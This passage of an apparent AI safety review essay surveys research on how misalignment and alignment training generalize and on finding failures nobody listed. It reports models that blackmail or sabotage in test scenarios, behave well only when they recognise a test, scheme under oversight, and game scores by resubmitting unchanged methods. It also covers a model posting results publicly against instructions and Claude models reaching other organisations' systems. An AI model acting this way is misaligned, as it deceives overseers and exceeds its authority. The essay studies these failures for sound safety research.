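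This resembles what Mintun and colleagues found for image distortions. The prediction is less precise than the figure suggests, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances from the training data, which hides differences between individual prompts, and reported the model layer with the best correlation. For three of the four datasets, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. This was not true of the insecure code dataset, where distance still predicted misbehaviour.

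An experiment on format gives stronger evidence that surface features of the data matter. Researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format in either direction cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If the model had learned only that it should be harmful, the format should have made little difference.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found another regularity. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a formula that was much the same across models and most training settings:

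Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain).

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of domains. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a trait that appeared in 84% of answers in the training domain would appear in about 54% in the new one. If training were weaker and the trait appeared in only 50% of answers in the training domain, it would appear in about 31% in the new one.

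Sycophancy spread almost completely, with nearly equal rates in old and new domains, while unsafe advice spread less. Fine-tuning only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made no clear difference to sycophancy. How far a trait spreads may therefore depend on the trait and on which layers are trained, even for one model.

Both traits stayed the same when the domain changed, so this experiment measures how a known failure spreads to new topics. It also installed the traits rather than removing them, and a fix may not spread the same way as the fault.

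### A shared character or similar prompts?

The main alternative to the distance account is that the model already contains something like a set of characters, or *personas*, and that bad training data makes a reckless one more prominent. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical responses twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations between the two prompts overlapped heavily across four unrelated domains, including code.

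Nadaf then blocked those shared directions while fine-tuning the model on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the directions help cause misalignment, at least in this model. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment does not show that they control only the spread of misalignment beyond that behaviour.

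The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Li and colleagues found that the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but almost unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code. Removing the direction found with insecure code increased misalignment in the medical model. Harmful fine-tuning produced a relationship with distance, but prompting a model to play an evil character did not, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a single evil persona.

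A weaker version of the persona account could still be right. Training might draw on a structure shared by many domains but have the most effect on prompts that resemble the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict where misalignment appears afterwards, which fits both accounts.

In Nadaf's experiment, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains produced more general misalignment than concentrating it in one, and more than the separate effects of the four combined would explain. If training on good behaviour works the same way, a developer with a fixed number of examples should spread them across domains.

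### Does good behaviour spread too?

OpenAI ran the most direct test, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as honesty, caution and willingness to accept correction, in 12 domains. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. The control model received the same amount of training on the usual data only.

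The model improved by 20.1 points on new conversations of the same type and by an average of 9.1 points on 53 other tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users. The ratio of the second gain to the first, after accounting for the control, is about 0.45. This is only a rough measure of transfer because the tests have different scales, but the gain is substantial. The model beat the control on 44 of the 53 tests and was significantly worse on three.

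In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The model still did better than the control on 17 of 19 tests outside health. The table shows four of these. Higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Test | Control | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
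| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the first is large. Coding tasks have little to do with health, so similarity between the topics cannot easily explain it.

The conversations alone did not produce the improvement. When the researchers used the full set of domains, the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any.

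More frequent refusals explain part of the gain. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the control, and 2.7% of ordinary chats, compared with 1.5%. But it still scored better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only prompts that neither model refused. This is stronger evidence than most work on jailbreaks and prompt injection offers, because that work often left it unclear whether a model had learned anything beyond refusing more.

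These tests used new topics but often looked for kinds of failure that were already known. The 15 traits came from a list of concerns in alignment research, including dishonesty, loopholes in rewards and the pursuit of power. If a model rewarded for honesty about medicine is also honest on other topics, the trait has transferred, which is useful, but dishonesty was already on the list. Leaving one trait out of training and then testing for it would better show whether training prevents unlisted failures. Jagadeesh and colleagues instead trained on all 15 traits and tested seven of them.

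Their comparison of OpenAI's released models also gives little support to the idea of one general tendency to behave well. Across models, the average rank correlation between alignment tests was only 0.11. Some groups of tests correlated more strongly, so there may be several partly separate tendencies. If so, the effects of training could spread within a group without preventing a failure outside it.

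*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) held out categories of harm more strictly. The researchers fine-tuned a model trained only to be helpful on examples that followed a written set of ethical principles, after filtering out particular safety categories. The model became significantly safer on the missing categories. But such a model has a lot of room to improve on safety, so a general habit of declining harmful requests could account for much of the gain. That habit would be less useful against a failure that does not begin with a harmful request.

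### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Training might transfer more widely if it teaches a model why an action is wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in fictional workplace scenarios. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour after each kind of training.

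| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model also discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of the right action in scenarios similar to the test helped surprisingly little. Training it on advice conversations was far more efficient, even though they were less like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself.

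The bigger difference appeared outside these scenarios. Training on similar scenarios lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best on that audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training directly against a test can therefore stop the test from detecting a problem that is still there.

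Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on reasons matters more than training on actions. The results fit this, but reasons were not the only thing that changed. To make the advice data, a model rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's *constitution*, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting could make the advice better and more careful, as well as better explained.

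In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reasons from that of extra detail. They trained models on documents about their intended principles before showing them examples of good behaviour. For example, two copies of a Llama model learned the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, after reading different explanations for them. The copy that had read about affordability went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the one that had read about American values became more pro-American on political questions. The examples were identical, so the explanations must have affected how the models generalised from them.

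The researchers then used the method against agentic misalignment. The examples were simple conversations, and the test put the model in charge of a company's email. They compared the method with a version of *deliberative alignment*, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

| Model | No alignment training | Deliberative alignment | Documents, then examples |
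|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents' advantage can disappear with enough data. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, its misbehaviour fell almost to zero with or without the documents.

Starting from five rules, the researchers either explained the values behind each rule or added many specific subrules, keeping the total length the same. Both versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the five rules alone. Explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. Listing more cases is still worthwhile where possible, but explanations may help where the list is ambiguous.

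However, the main test did not involve an unlisted failure, because the documents discussed at length what could lead the email agent to misbehave: self-preservation and the protection of goals. The experiment shows that a model can apply a principle learned from documents and conversations to a very different task. It remains unclear whether learning that principle would help with a failure the principle doesn't cover.

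### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

A model may also learn to behave well only in prompts that resemble its training. A hint of this comes from a test of research sabotage, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model's safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same problem after attempts to fix emergent misalignment. It tested three common remedies: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which openly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model does not adopt it in general. Treated models could score 0% for misalignment on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data. However, the remedies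 often reduced misbehaviour even when those cues were present.

Desirable traits can also come to depend on a prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, models learned pairs of traits, one wanted and one unwanted, from examples that began with the same instruction. In one case, the wanted trait was answering in French, and it almost vanished along with the unwanted one when the researchers removed the instruction. Rewording the instruction thousands of ways during training brought it back, much as varied wording had helped GPT-3.5 resist new cues. But in most of the experiments, rewording also let the unwanted trait spread to prompts without the instruction. Each result comes from a single training run on a fairly weak model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

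The most important cue may be a sign that the model is being tested. A model trained against scheming could learn to stop scheming, or it could learn to recognise the tests and behave well in them, and its scores would be the same either way. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to behave differently under oversight, even when the training never shows or rewards scheming. The researchers found almost no signs that their model recognised the tests, before or after training. This makes their result easier to interpret, but readers can't assume the same of models in other studies.

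Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to address this problem with prompts from real users, which should look less like a test. Their model beat the control on 14 of the 16 tests that used such prompts, by an average of 3.6 points, so it is unlikely that the model behaved better only in artificial tests. But the gain was well below the 9.1-point average across all 53 tests. It is unclear whether this is because the model recognised the artificial tests or because it had less room to improve on ordinary requests.

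Comparisons between released models are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injections significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace tasks. OpenAI also found a trend, which it is still investigating, that could make the model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Successive models differ in many ways, so these results do not show that training against one failure prevented another, or that the improvements caused the new concern.

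## How can developers find alignment failures nobody listed?

After a developer trains a model to pass a test, a good score on that test is weak evidence about failures the training left out, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail. Similarly, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that although companies publish alignment benchmark scores, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. To learn about unlisted failures, a developer needs evidence that the training has not shaped.

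### Reserving some failures for testing

A developer who knows of ten kinds of failure could train a model against seven and use the other three only for testing. If those three become rarer than in a control, the training has probably done more than remove the behaviours it targeted. Measuring behaviours that the training didn't target can also reveal harm, such as the greater compliance with harmful requests that Africa and Mani found after consistency training.

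Researchers already know about the reserved failures and have built tests for them, so they are an imperfect stand-in for unlisted ones. A failure may be missing from the list because it is rare, hard to spot or confined to more capable models, and training may do less to prevent such a failure. Results on the reserved failures therefore probably somewhat overstate how well training prevents unlisted ones.

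Leaving a category out of training keeps a known fault in the model while the test lasts. Few developers would accept this in a released model if the fault were dangerous. They can avoid it by leaving the category out of a research copy, measuring what happens, and then training the released model against all ten categories. The result then describes the training method, not the released model. Leaving out each category in turn would take ten copies, which requires little compute for small models but a lot for a frontier model.

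A reserved test also becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between methods, because the choice favours methods that suit that particular test or scored well on it by chance. For this reason, in their study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues counted only their Petri audits as the final test, not the held-out benchmark they had used to choose among methods.

They also warn that the best of about 150 noisy scores will be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high on average. Some of the AI agents in the study tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

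Held-out test categories become less informative as developers reuse them. A developer can slow this by saving one category for a single final test. New failures discovered during deployment can replace the categories that are no longer informative, but developers will be under pressure to train against those failures immediately.

### What a clean record can show

Counting failures in a large sample of situations has a big advantage over testing for particular ones, because it covers any failure that the developer would notice, listed or not. If a model fails in a share p of situations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

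p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Bringing the limit down to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, which would rarely be affordable for an agent whose tasks last for hours.

The trials must be independent. A thousand rewordings of ten scenarios may provide little more information than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure only show that the rate is below about 26%. (The 3/n rule slightly overestimates this limit for such small samples.) The limit also applies only to situations like those sampled. Finding no failures in short conversations doesn't establish a limit on the failure rate in tasks that run for days.

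Finally, the developer has to notice the failures. If a monitor catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. Nobody knows this percentage for failures that nobody has described. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss cases even when the developer knows what to look for. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring about incidents of this kind, but it is little evidence about failures that do not involve the internet.

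### Estimating how many failures are of a new kind

A developer who has already recorded many failures can estimate how often the next one will be of a kind not yet seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of failures recorded.

If 500 recorded failures include 20 kinds that appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure is a new kind is 20 ÷ 500 = 4%. If we remove one of the 500 records at random, there is a 4% chance that its kind is missing from the other 499, because this happens only when the record belongs to one of those 20 kinds. The next failure should be a new kind about as often.

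The 4% estimate is uncertain even when the method's assumptions hold. If ten other kinds of failure had appeared exactly twice, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.5%. The 4% is a share of failures, so if one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, a new kind of failure will turn up about once in 25,000 conversations. The estimate doesn't measure how serious a new kind would be.

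The estimate assumes that the records are independent draws from a fixed mix of situations and that people sort them into kinds consistently. It also depends heavily on how finely they sort. If the developer counts lying about medicine and lying about money as two kinds, more kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will rise.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 failures per million conversations. If training then removes 90% of the listed kinds but none of the others, unlisted kinds will make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

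| Failures per million conversations | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Listed kinds | 960 | 96 |
| Unlisted kinds | 40 | 40 |
| Unlisted share of all failures | 4% | 29% |

The model has become much safer overall, but the old estimate of 4% is now far too low. The developer would need a new sample from the trained model.

This also suggests a way to measure transfer without reserving any categories. The developer freezes the list of known kinds of failure, trains one model against them alongside a control, and collects new failures from both. If failures missing from the list are rarer in the trained model, the training also protects against kinds that nobody selected for the test. This method requires a lot of data, because at 40 such failures per million conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about four.

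The 3/n limit and the Good–Turing estimate don't hold against an adaptive opponent, because its next attempt is not drawn at random from the same distribution as past attempts. For example, KataGo's clean record against the original cyclic attacker was no guide to how often it would lose to new attackers.

### Searching without a list

Failures too rare to appear in a random sample may still be easy to find with a deliberate search. In an open-ended audit, a person or a model invents situations, observes how the target model behaves, and investigates anything suspicious. Petri automates this with AI models.

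Audits can reveal problems that fixed tests miss. For example, an audit showed that Kutasov and colleagues had gained little by training on scenarios similar to the test.

How widely an audit searches depends on its instructions. Chen and colleagues used Petri to look for the ten failures they had trained against, not for new ones. An AI auditor may also overlook what the target model overlooks, especially if the same developer made both, much as a Go program that practises only against itself can miss its own weaknesses.

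Ordinary use has exposed some failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. When OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access, the model took unwanted actions that none of the company's pre-release tests had caught. In one case, it published its results in a public code repository although it had been told to post them only on Slack. Earlier models had given up at obstacles, so tests designed around them had not covered what a more persistent model might do.

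OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model and strengthened its monitoring. It found that the model had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training this ability helped it stay aligned for longer. Improving the model's performance on the new tests also made it behave more safely in use. In the weeks after access resumed, OpenAI saw no serious cases of the model getting around its safeguards. Limited release worked well here because the early failures were recoverable, but it would be a poor way to discover failures that could do irreversible harm the first time they occur.

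A developer can get some of the benefit of real use before release. In *deployment simulation*, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, replaces the older model's reply in each with one written by the new model, and checks the new replies for problems. According to algeriatech.news, OpenAI did this with 1.3 million conversations and found a kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 that conventional tests had missed. The method also predicted the direction of changes correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard benchmarks.

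*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that deployment simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service handling a billion messages a day could therefore produce almost 5,000 such failures daily, all unmeasured. The method also uses past conversations with an older model, and people may give a more capable model new kinds of work.

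Simulated use and audits complement each other. Simulation can estimate how common a failure will be. An audit can find rare failures, but it can't estimate how often they will occur because the auditor chose the situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses both, along with fixed tests for known risks and monitoring during training and use.

### Predicting failures from the training data

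All of these methods require a trained model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict failures before training, which would let a developer fix the data first. They also worry that repeatedly finding failures and training against them can overfit the model to the tests, or even teach it to hide its misalignment.

They built over 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a particular model on particular data will make a particular failure significantly more common, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. They measured the outcomes with multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer.

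Their forecaster works in three steps.

1. An AI agent reads the training data and reports anything in it that might corrupt a model.
2. Another AI reader uses the report to score how strongly the data pushes towards the failure in question, and towards misbehaviour in general.
3. A logistic regression combines these two scores with how often the failure appeared in past experiments and how often the model already shows it.

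The test used the five most capable models and data that the forecaster had not seen. The table shows how often each forecaster assigns a higher risk to a random case in which the failure increased than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Each model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Best frontier model, simply asked | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
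| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs | 0.785 |
| Regression on the four inputs | 0.801 |

On a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, the regression was right 69.7% of the time. The failure increased in only about 22% of the original cases. At that rate, if the regression were equally accurate on both outcomes, only about 39% of its warnings would be correct, and the failure would increase in about 11% of the cases it passed as safe. This is accurate enough for deciding which data to inspect first, but not for approving data without testing the resulting model.

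Using the forecasts to filter out suspicious examples had mixed results. On a real dataset of training conversations, filtering often reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions. In Petri audits of GPT-4.1, fine-tuning raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped. The forecaster had learned to predict multiple-choice answers, which may not reflect what a model does in a long conversation. The experiments also covered only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, a small part of how developers train frontier models.

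The test used new models and data but no new failures. Each forecast is about a named failure, so the method cannot yet warn of one that nobody has listed. However, the regression relied almost entirely on the score for misbehaviour in general, which also closely tracked how many of the 16 failures appeared after training. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict that some failure will appear without knowing which. Chen, Lee and colleagues propose testing this by leaving some failures out of the forecaster's training, but they have not done so.

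### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts to judge how likely the company's models are to have failures that it has not found. The report argues that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown form of misalignment that broadly affects their behaviour. It combines four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and direct assessment of their behaviour.

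None of the four is decisive. Anthropic concludes from two of them that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the overall risk of serious harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

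In October, three researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because alignment training or safeguards would prevent one. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

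Agreement on these grounds gives little reassurance about future models, because limits on capability will matter less as models improve. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the report's limitations. If those limits on capability disappeared, the case for low risk would depend much more on the evidence about misalignment that METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

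### When a model recognises a test

In its risk report, Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that this could weaken the results of the company's alignment assessment.

Tests can also miss occasional misbehaviour this way. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 1% of situations it takes to be real. Its failure rate in tests will be 0.01%, so there is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests will show no failures. The 3/n rule would then put the rate below 0.03%, although the rate in real use is 1%, over 30 times higher. More tests of the same kind would not correct the error, because they would measure the same misleading rate more precisely.

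Several methods for finding unlisted failures are unreliable if the model has learned to behave well whenever it seems to be under test. Developers can leave some categories of failure out of training and test on them later, but such a model will do well on those too, so its training will seem to have generalized. The Good–Turing estimate counts only recorded failures, so it leaves out kinds that appear only when the model thinks nobody is testing it. An auditor's invented scenario may look artificial, which could reveal the test to the model. Forecasts have the same problem because the forecaster learns from test results.

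Deployment simulation uses real conversations, so it is harder for the model to recognise as a test. But the simulation is harder to make realistic when the model has to use tools over many steps. Monitoring actual use avoids artificial scenarios, but developers find a failure only after it has happened.

A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse than usual. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude discounted evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. Training a model to assume that every situation might be a test would not have prevented this and could have made it more likely.
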